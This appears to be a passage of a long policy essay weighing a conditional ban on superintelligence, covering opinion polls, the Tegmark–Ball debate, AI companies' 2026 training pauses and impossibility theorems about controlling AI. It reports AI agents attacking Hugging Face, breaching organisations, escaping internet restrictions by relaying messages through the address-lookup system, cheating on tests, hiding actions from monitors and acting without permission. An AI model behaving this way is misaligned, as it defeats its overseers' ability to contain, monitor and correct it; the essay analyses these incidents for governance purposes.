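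The 64 percent that the Future of Life Institute reports combines two answers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 percent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. (Transformer discloses that the institute funds its publisher.) So only about a third of Americans chose a pause that evidence of safety could end, and nearly as many chose a permanent ban. Hardin's press release describes the whole 64 percent as wanting scientific agreement first, but in Bryson Gillette's summary, one answer was "never" and the other required confirmation of safety without specifying that scientists had to agree.

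The 5 percent are the respondents who wanted developers to build superhuman AI "as quickly as possible", a position that the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) calls the status quo. Bryson Gillette counts 16 percent as "bought in" because it includes people who would leave development to normal business processes, which many would also call the status quo. The firm classed another 16 percent's answers as ambiguous. When Tegmark says that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, he is counting everyone except the 5 percent, including people who would leave development to normal business processes, people who gave ambiguous answers and people who were unsure.

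The poll still shows that opponents of building superhuman AI under current conditions outnumbered supporters by four to one, after reading about its benefits and risks. But the petition's condition is about support for going ahead once scientists are satisfied, which the poll indicates only roughly. If the 30 percent meant "never" literally, a demonstration could win over at most about 70 percent, and that assumes everyone who was ambiguous or unsure would agree. People could disagree about whether 70 percent is "strong" support.

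Other polls show that responses depend on what is asked. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025 about a pause that would last only until stronger regulations were in place. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a Data for Progress poll that asked voters about a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence as a single proposal, so the result doesn't show how many would have supported the ban alone.

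*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters that June. Pollsters offered the same temporary ban against two different alternatives. The ban would cover systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

| Pollster | What people were asked to judge | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | A temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% | 16% |
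| Data for Progress | A temporary pause on advanced AI, with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute | Building no smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban until research proves safety, or no regulation | 63% for the ban | 17% for no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban until research proves safety, or mandatory safety standards | 21% for the ban | 66% for standards |

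More than four-fifths of voters accepted something close to Yampolskiy's exit condition when asked about it alone, but only about a fifth chose a conditional ban when mandatory standards were also an option. These answers may be consistent, since the standards included guardrails against AI evading human control and voters may have thought they would get the same safety without a ban. People also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody mentions its drawbacks. Whoever wrote the question for an official poll could therefore have a large influence on the result.

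Unease about AI is easier to establish than support for any particular rule. In October 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. All these polls covered only the United States, but a superintelligent system that escaped control would affect people everywhere.

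### Referendums, legislatures and regulators

A referendum would give public consent a clear date and result. But it would have the same problem with wording as a poll, and much more money would go into the campaign. The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, so Congress or the states would have to create one. A vote also captures opinion on a single day, so someone would have to decide whether consent expired if the public changed its mind while the developer was still building.

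Legislatures can reconsider their decisions, and their members can weigh safety against jobs, medicine and national security, which a scientific panel has no mandate to do. But legislators are poorly placed to judge a safety case themselves. A panel or regulator therefore seems suited to judge the petition's scientific condition, and a legislature its condition of public consent. With this split, either body could keep the pause going after the other was satisfied.

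In a January 2026 debate on an international moratorium, members of the House of Lords discussed who might fill these roles. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Hunt praised the Warnock committee, which drew up rules for research on human embryos in the 1980s. The committee proposed that scientists stop experimenting on an embryo after 14 days. At the time, scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days, so society had settled the moral question before the technology arrived. Lord Tarassenko, who thought a moratorium unenforceable, supported a similar commission for superintelligence.

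The precedent is attractive, but the committee chose a time limit, which anyone can check with a calendar. A commission on superintelligence could set an equally firm limit, and an inspector might still be unable to tell whether a system had crossed it. The Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium until people could build wisdom and love into machines and shut them down safely. Many people might consent on roughly those terms, but no laboratory could submit evidence that its machine had been given love.

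Britain's AI Security Institute could do some of the technical work. It had tested more than 30 models by then, but only because companies agreed to let it. Tarassenko asked the government to consider giving the institute a legal power to demand access. Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the government, said that working closely with the laboratories was the best way to proceed and that she could not speculate about legislation. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill can report what it finds, but it could hardly forbid that company to build.

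### The Tegmark–Ball debate

Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants a regulator that can refuse approval. In the debate that Shapira hosted, he defended the institute's petition with the same comparison to medicines that Yampolskiy makes. He stressed that the experts who weigh a drug's benefits against its harms are independent and have no money at stake. He called for an "FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, and complained that American sandwiches were more heavily regulated than superintelligence.

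Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, replied that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition would ban things people want. He imagined a system that had solved the great open problems of mathematics and was a better lawyer and programmer than any human. He saw nothing inherently dangerous in such a system and expected one by about 2030. His example seems less hypothetical since Anthropic announced its proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

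Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. It could list harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require the company to show that its system will not cause them. The regulator would turn the company away until it could show this. This is a good answer to the problem of definition, but, as Ball pointed out, it changes the proposal from a ban on superintelligence to a licensing system for advanced AI.

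Ball then argued that no regulator asks a company to prove a negative. Aviation officials check many positive claims about an aircraft's parts, such as whether a turbine blade meets a materials standard, but do not demand proof that the aircraft will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write a list of such claims for a system as general as a superintelligence. Tegmark said regulators could set a target and let companies work out how to meet it. He gave the example of nuclear reactors, whose builders must show by calculation before construction that the risk of a meltdown is below the legal limit.

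The reactor is a better model for the petition than the drug, because a reactor must be approved before it is built. But reactor engineers can base their calculation on long experience with pumps, valves and earlier reactors, and nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a superintelligent system. Ball therefore has the stronger case on whether the rule is workable. Tegmark could accept that and still want the rule, because it would stop a company that cannot do the calculation from building the system.

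Ball's deeper objection was that the many established interests AI threatens would use a licensing board with such broad powers to block useful systems, for instance because those systems would eliminate jobs. He also thought that early rules fix early assumptions in place. The FDA, he said, tests drugs on large populations because its founders believed a disease was the same in everyone, and it is now badly suited to treatments tailored to one patient. He preferred to let companies release technology, hold them liable for the damage and write standards from experience.

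Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that liability does not help then and that extreme risks are a classic reason for making rules in advance. Tegmark agreed that a board might block good systems because of vaguer worries. He said he would be happy to start with a single light requirement that a company, before launching a system, make a good quantitative case that it will not overthrow the US government. Ball said he would not support a law that had the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would not worry much about the outcome.

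By then they were arguing more about odds than about institutions. Ball said that without further regulation, the probability of AI taking over and killing huge numbers of people was about 0.01 percent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent if companies could legally launch superintelligence without any regulator like the FDA to stop them. Ball's figure should not carry much weight, since The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* reports that he later said he had made it up on the spot. Nathan Labenz, who hosts that podcast, had signed the petition but didn't love the idea of an FDA for AI. He thought the popularity of the FDA comparison supported Ball's view that turning the petition into policy would be hard.

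Ball also doubted that a company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have released it either if they had known.

In an earlier exchange online, Ball had said he would have kept quiet about a petition that said only "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to "until proven safe" because he did not see how research could continue under that condition. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that this surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed the petition's organisers added the condition to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz, who signed the petition, doubts that Ball would have stayed silent. Like Jan Leike, he would settle for an acceptable risk instead of a proof.

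Tegmark told Ball that the petition was vague on purpose. He had argued online that campaigners against child labour did not have to define "child" first, and that experts can settle the details once the public has made its wishes clear. That is a fair defence of a petition, but it leaves experts to solve the problem Ball raised at the start. Tegmark's light requirement would apply before a company launches a system, but after it has built one.

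## What happened when AI companies paused their own work

Since 2023 several AI companies have promised to stop if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards, a commitment much like the one Tegmark wants to impose on them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. No government has tried a conditional pause on advanced AI, so these episodes are the closest evidence of how one might start and end.

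### Promises to stop

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a specified dangerous ability, work will stop until matching safeguards exist. A company might promise, for example, that if its model can break into well-protected computers by itself, the company will train nothing stronger until it can keep that model from escaping or being stolen. The promise sets both a trigger for the pause and a condition for ending it. That exit condition is much easier to meet than Yampolskiy's because it covers only the next step. Once the safeguards match the model, the company can continue until the next threshold.

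Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for such policies in 2023. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted an immediate worldwide pause on improving general models and on making more of the chips used to train them. The pause would have ended when people knew how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resumed before they went beyond that point. He thought the world might spend decades alternating between small advances and pauses.

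Most people did not share Karnofsky's views, so he supported if-then commitments as a compromise. Someone who thought the danger was far off could still promise to stop when it arrived. Karnofsky cared more about getting wide agreement that a pause might be necessary than about getting the conditions right the first time, because people could revise them later. But people can also weaken the conditions, and they have the strongest reason to do so when a pause is about to set them back. Karnofsky himself thought company policies were not enough without regulation.

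### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, defining levels of capability and the protections each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with its own safety procedures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares company policies and describes similar conditions for halting work at other companies.

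Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's explanation that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but it had not. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* adds that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

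Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause therefore became least likely in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old promise with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and risk reports, with rules for outside review of those reports. The public can learn a good deal about a model from risk reports, but they do not stop anyone from training the next one.

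Anthropic's reasoning is serious, but the company had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to stop means little if it holds only while stopping is easy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

Anthropic deleted its exit condition without having to show that anyone had met it. It could do this because it had written the policy and was the only party bound by it. By 8 July it had issued four more versions of the policy. A legislature can also rewrite its conditions, but it has to do so in public and by a vote that excludes the companies that want to resume.

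### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI said that its own if-then policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and that it had already done so. Most of its pauses that year affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Anthropic later delayed pretraining, the stage before that, in which a model learns to predict text.

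| What stopped | Trigger | What the company wanted first | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Better-protected research systems and wider monitoring | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The attack, and signs that Astra had critical hacking abilities | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Until 28 August |
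| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | An agent's escape from internet restrictions on 20 September | A confirmed repair and more security testing | 11 days by OpenAI's count, until 1 October |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

In each of these cases, the company that wanted to resume decided whether it could.

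The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, happened during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then reviewed each type of work separately and let some restart under new controls. It gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the better-protected systems. A law could set the same priority, which would partly answer the worry that a pause would block the research needed to end it.

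On 7 August OpenAI said that Astra might have reached its "Critical" level for hacking. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that no leading laboratory had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", but did not say in its announcement how much would be enough. tbreak reports that Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called the announcement "the case for safety by press release".

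The run restarted ten days after that announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and gives some evidence that alignment had improved. Researchers had given models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets within reach, so that a model could try to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This large difference is weaker evidence than it appears, because Astra can recognise tests.

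Anthropic also stopped some work that summer. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

### An escape during training

OpenAI next paused training after an agent got around its internet restrictions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) notes that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites. But OpenAI's own report, quoted at length in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), says it paused because the agent had got around the restrictions.

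The agent was supposed to identify the author of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tested its network access and found it could still reach the system that looks up internet addresses. It used that system to pass messages to an outside chatbot. After the chatbot correctly told it the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions, most containing clues from its task.

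OpenAI's safety case for the training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The run also failed to stop automatically when it should have, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August OpenAI had said it expected staff to respond to the most serious alerts by pausing the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

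OpenAI gave two versions of its condition for resuming. It told reporters that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but outsiders cannot check a company's confidence. The version in its report was more precise. It required OpenAI to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own defences to find weaknesses. But it did not specify what red-teaming result would count as a pass.

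In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI describes how its test agents escaped their sealed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws the agents had used and resumed training on 1 October. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could do so with more effort. OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, only six days before it resumed training, so the 11 days appear to be counted from the escape.

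Three weeks later, on 23 October, the public learned that training had restarted, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They had found the flaws in a separate review earlier in the year, so their report does not show that OpenAI resumed too early. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

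OpenAI never resumed training the model that escaped, and soon afterwards it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that tests had found Astra more deceptive than its predecessor and prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission. A company can give up on one model because it can train another, and OpenAI hoped to reuse Astra's base model for later versions. Under a ban on superintelligence, developers would have no such substitute.

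### Anthropic's six-week delay

No incident forced Anthropic's last delay of the year, which the company chose nine months after deleting its promise to pause. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but outsiders then have no rule to hold it to if it decides not to.

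The delay will last until at least January. According to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026), Amodei said it could continue beyond then if Anthropic had not made enough progress on its safeguards. An extension would be better evidence that this condition matters than anything Anthropic has announced so far. The delay may still have little effect on the wider race if Lifland's estimate for a delay of this length is right.

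### Why the pauses ended quickly

OpenAI's main pauses each ended within weeks, but this is only slight evidence against the fear that a conditional pause would become permanent. OpenAI was mostly trying to fix things that engineers know how to fix, such as a network filter or a monitoring system. Nobody asked the company to show that people could control a superintelligence, and it did not claim that they could.

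OpenAI also had strong reasons to finish quickly. It wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing that the monitored work needed. Every extra day of a pause cost the company money and gave its rivals time. A public licensing board would have almost the opposite incentives, because the public would blame it for a disaster but it would lose little by making a company wait.

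The company pauses are therefore mainly evidence that people may end a conditional pause too early. Anthropic removed a condition that could have become expensive, and OpenAI wrote its own conditions and decided for itself when it had met them. A pause could last indefinitely only if someone other than the developer had the power to refuse permission to resume, and no company gave anyone that power in 2026.

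### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, three days after announcing its pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for future training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

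The proposal would require developers to argue that a training run is safe before it could go ahead, whereas OpenAI's summer pauses began after something had gone wrong. It would apply Yampolskiy's default to one training run at a time.

A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's procedure. The safety case has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. An employee from outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that relies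 on that case.

Giving each reviewer a veto is cautious in principle, because one sceptic can stop a run. But the reviewers all work for the company, which can replace anyone who says no too often. The dissent report may be more useful, because it makes someone responsible for finding the kind of assumption that proved false in September.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. They address some known weaknesses of safety tests. Under them, developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits above which work cannot proceed. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good might learn to hide its intentions. Mowshowitz did not know whether this would be enough,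 but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

By mid-November OpenAI was using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release. An internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, and a board committee of OpenAI's parent foundation may oversee them, wording that leaves the company a good deal of discretion.

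OpenAI also signed agreements that month with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training has encouraged models to undermine their overseers and whether anyone would notice if the models tried.

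Apollo can publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the removals affect those conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Its reports could reveal that OpenAI had restarted a run too soon, but OpenAI's proposal gives the vetoes to the company's own leaders.

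## What follows if the required capabilities are impossible

OpenAI could end its pauses within weeks in 2026 because its engineers knew how to repair a network filter. Yampolskiy's exit condition may require something that nobody can ever do. If C stands for the capability, or set of capabilities, that a law demands, the argument that the pause would be permanent goes like this:

1. The pause ends only if someone demonstrates C.
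2. Nobody can achieve C.
3. Therefore the pause never ends.

The argument also depends on two unstated assumptions, that assessors never accept a faulty demonstration and that governments never abandon the rule. If either assumption is false, the pause could end even though C is impossible. The premises therefore show only that the pause could never end as intended.

The pause would last just as long if developers could achieve C but could not demonstrate it. That possibility matters because most of the theorems cited in this debate concern what people can check rather than what they can build.

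### What "impossible" can mean

Something is logically impossible if its description contradicts itself. For example, nobody can have perfect control over a machine that must carry out every order, because one possible order is "Disobey this order", and the machine fails whatever it does. If C were logically impossible, no discovery could change that, and the pause would be permanent for every possible design.

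C might instead be impossible only for a certain kind of system. Perhaps nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a program that is allowed to rewrite itself without restriction. Developers could then try to meet the condition with a program that is not allowed to rewrite itself, and the pause would be permanent only for superintelligence of the self-rewriting kind.

C might also be possible in principle but impossible in practice, because it would take more time, money or cooperation than any institution has. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, about 10⁴⁴ by one estimate, so an exhaustive search would reveal perfect play, but no computer could finish it. Better tools can later make a practically impossible task possible, sometimes without much warning.

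Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion, which he called a "perpetual safety machine" on the Lex Fridman Podcast, implies that a law of nature makes controlling superintelligence impossible. Engineers can dismiss a perpetual motion machine without examining it because it would break laws of thermodynamics that have survived well over a century of testing. Nobody has found a law as well established about the control of intelligent machines. The nearest candidates are theorems about what computers can and cannot work out.

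### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. The problem of determining which will happen for a given program and input is called the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single method can solve it for every program and every input.

Suppose someone claims to have written a checker that always correctly predicts whether a program will stop. A programmer can write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is therefore wrong about this program. The same argument applies to every possible checker, including any that a superintelligent machine might write.

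In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it does. Never harming anyone is one such behaviour. Rice's theorem covers only behaviour, so anyone can still check whether a program's text is shorter than a hundred lines.

Mathematicians do not dispute either theorem. Both rule out a method that works for every program, but neither rules out proving that a particular program stops or is safe.

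### The containment theorem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies these theorems to a perfect guard. Before a superintelligent machine acts, the guard examines the machine's program and the state of the world and predicts whether running the program would harm people. It blocks the program if it predicts harm and allows it otherwise.

The proof that no such guard can exist uses a program with two steps. It first runs some other program, chosen arbitrarily and sealed off from the world. If, and only if, the sealed program finishes, the outer program then does something harmful. A guard that could always predict the harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

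The proof is sound, but to apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues have to assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program that any computer can run, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that it can do at least one harmful thing. An ordinary laptop can also run any program, ignoring memory limits, so the proof does not depend on the machine's intelligence. They acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that a phone app will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligent system that adapts as it learns.

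Their guard also has to let every harmless program through, which is more than safety requires. A less ambitious guard could allow only the programs it had proved harmless. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would reject many harmless ones because it could not find a proof. Turing's and Rice's theorems do not rule out this guard, and it would be enough for a licensing board. The board can end a pause safely without judging every possible AI correctly, as long as it recognises one safe design and refuses whenever it is in doubt.

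Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could help. In the best case, they write, people would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is much less of a problem for a law that caps risk than for one that requires certainty, since the theorem puts no lower limit on the error rate.

### Programs designed to be checked

A month after the paper appeared, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone who reads the code can predict what it will do, although no method can predict what every program will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians have still proved Pythagoras'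 theorem. CSER adds that engineers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs, which would remove the assumption the containment theorem needs.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this argument. They argue that software verification methods work only on highly restricted programs, and that people want superintelligence for problems such as epidemics and climate change, which no restricted program could handle. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering that no theorem supports.

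The busy beaver problem, an example Alfonseca and colleagues used in 2021, supports both sides. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before it stops. No method can identify the busy beavers of every size, and Alfonseca and colleagues noted that nobody had managed to analyse about 40 programs with five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a machine-checked proof, so people can solve a particular case of a problem that has no general solution. But one six-state program writes more than 10^18,267 symbols before it stops. The methods needed to analyse larger programs become more complex without limit, and a superintelligent system would be far larger than any of these programs.

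In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) suggest how developers might avoid the general problem. They advise starting with a few components proved to have the desired property and combining them only in ways proved to preserve it, rather than building a powerful AI and then looking for a way to verify it. Developers can build any number of systems this way, and every one will have the property.

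Melo and colleagues also want every system to stop after a limited number of steps. If a program always stops and its inputs have a fixed length, an inspector can in principle check it by trying every input. But an input of 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible values, far too many to try. They therefore suggest a filter, a program that judges each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless one. They say the hard part is writing this program. To judge a superintelligent system's plan, it would have to predict the effects of something no human would have thought of.

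They later published the work under a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). The word "resolve" could mislead a legislator. If a system always stops, some method can eventually determine whether it is aligned, but that method might take longer than the age of the universe, and it might show that the system is not aligned.

### Systems that change themselves

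*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* objects that a proof about a system today may not hold after the system rewrites itself. If a rule for updating systems turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one, then under some technical conditions, no method can tell for every system whether the next update will leave its safety unchanged. The proof again uses Rice's theorem.

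The preprint concludes that only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate of safety. But it defines "narrow" unusually, as any system whose responses to given inputs have stopped changing, however many subjects it has mastered. A superintelligent system with fixed code and weights would count. A law could require developers to freeze both and get separate approval for each later version. This would give up some of the benefits of self-improvement, but it would not require a permanent ban on superintelligence. The preprint also concedes that the theorem may not apply if developers restrict the changes a system can make, and that whether any particular system becomes unsafe is an empirical question.

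Another of its theorems shows that a system could pass every inspection while always being unsafe, if inspectors only observe its behaviour on a finite list of inputs and fix the list for each inspection in advance. Someone could build the system to behave well on those inputs and badly on all others. This is a good reason not to lift a pause on test results alone. But the theorem does not cover inspectors who read the program itself, because they may be able to establish something about every input at once. For example, anyone who reads a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" can see that it will do the same thing whatever the input.

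### What the survey found

Yampolskiy mentioned a survey of impossibility results to Fridman. In it, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, marked which of the results somebody had proved and which were conjectures or rough arguments. The journal ACM Computing Surveys published it in 2023. Their verdicts on the results closest to Yampolskiy's toolbox are more cautious than his remarks on the podcast:

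| Claim | Verdict in the survey | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can verify all software and intelligent agents | Proved | Verifying particular programs |
| Nobody can reliably recognise in advance that a superintelligence will do harm | Proved | Designs that people can analyse, and small error rates |
| Nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superhuman AI | Proved, but not rigorously, because "superhuman" needs a definition | Imperfect forecasts that are good enough |
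| Nobody can remain safely in control of a superior intelligence | Proved, but not rigorously, and only "under degenerate conditions" | Every form of control except literal obedience |
| Nobody can communicate without ambiguity | Proved under strict assumptions | Languages other than natural ones |
| Nobody can explain certain decisions both accurately and comprehensibly | Not proved | The whole claim, since the argument treats every explanation as a proof |
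| Nobody can interrupt certain agents | Not proved, except under limited assumptions | Most of the claim |

The result about control matters most to the pause, but it is one of the weakest. According to the survey, the proof relies on paradoxes of self-reference, such as the order "Disobey this order". It covers only explicit control, or literal obedience. Brcic and Yampolskiy also point out that the proof applies equally to controlling other people, and even to self-control. People still run hospitals and airlines, so the proof does not rule out the sort of control that most organisations depend on.

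Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* points out that nobody has formally established that superintelligence is controllable. It also offers arguments and evidence from several fields that people could not fully control advanced AI. This supports putting the burden of proof on developers, as Yampolskiy wants. But the argument for a permanent pause requires proof that control is impossible, not just a lack of proof that it is possible.

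Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can obtain a 100 percent guarantee of safety, partly because deduction has limits and partly because people do not know the fundamental rules of the physical world in which an AI would act. They think probabilistic guarantees are attainable and ask how strong they would need to be.

If C means "a hundred percent indefinitely", as Yampolskiy told Fridman it should, his own survey shows that the second premise is true, and the pause is permanent from the start. But nobody could guarantee that an elevator is completely safe either, because it also operates in the physical world. A condition that no machine can meet cannot distinguish a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one. If C instead means a very low probability of catastrophe, neither the theorems nor the survey shows that it is impossible to meet.

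Some people who accept an impossibility proof recommend something other than a ban. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, claim to have proved that perfect alignment is unattainable for sufficiently general systems. They recommend "managed misalignment", in which many AI agents with different goals compete and cooperate so that none becomes dominant. It is hard to see what would stop several powerful agents from jointly disregarding people. Still, the proposal shows that a theorem about perfect alignment does not settle what governments should do, because they also need to decide how much imperfection is tolerable.

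### The objection from unlimited time

Yampolskiy answers that we cannot tolerate any imperfection in a machine that could kill everyone, because even a tiny yearly risk adds up over unlimited time. This is his best argument for requiring perfection, and it is partly right.

The impossibility argument is most convincing when applied to a system that is trying to escape. Engineers usually estimate failure rates by assuming that faults occur roughly at random, but an intelligent adversary looks for them. Yampolskiy told Fridman that the defender has to protect an infinite surface while the attacker needs only one exploit. In the Scientific American opinion essay *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Tamlyn Hunt similarly argues that a superintelligent machine would exploit "any tiny hole, no matter how small". If so, the rarity of a one-in-a-million flaw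 offers almost no protection, because the machine would find it. Hunt then asks only for a pause while the world debates AI safety, although no debate could remove every flaw.

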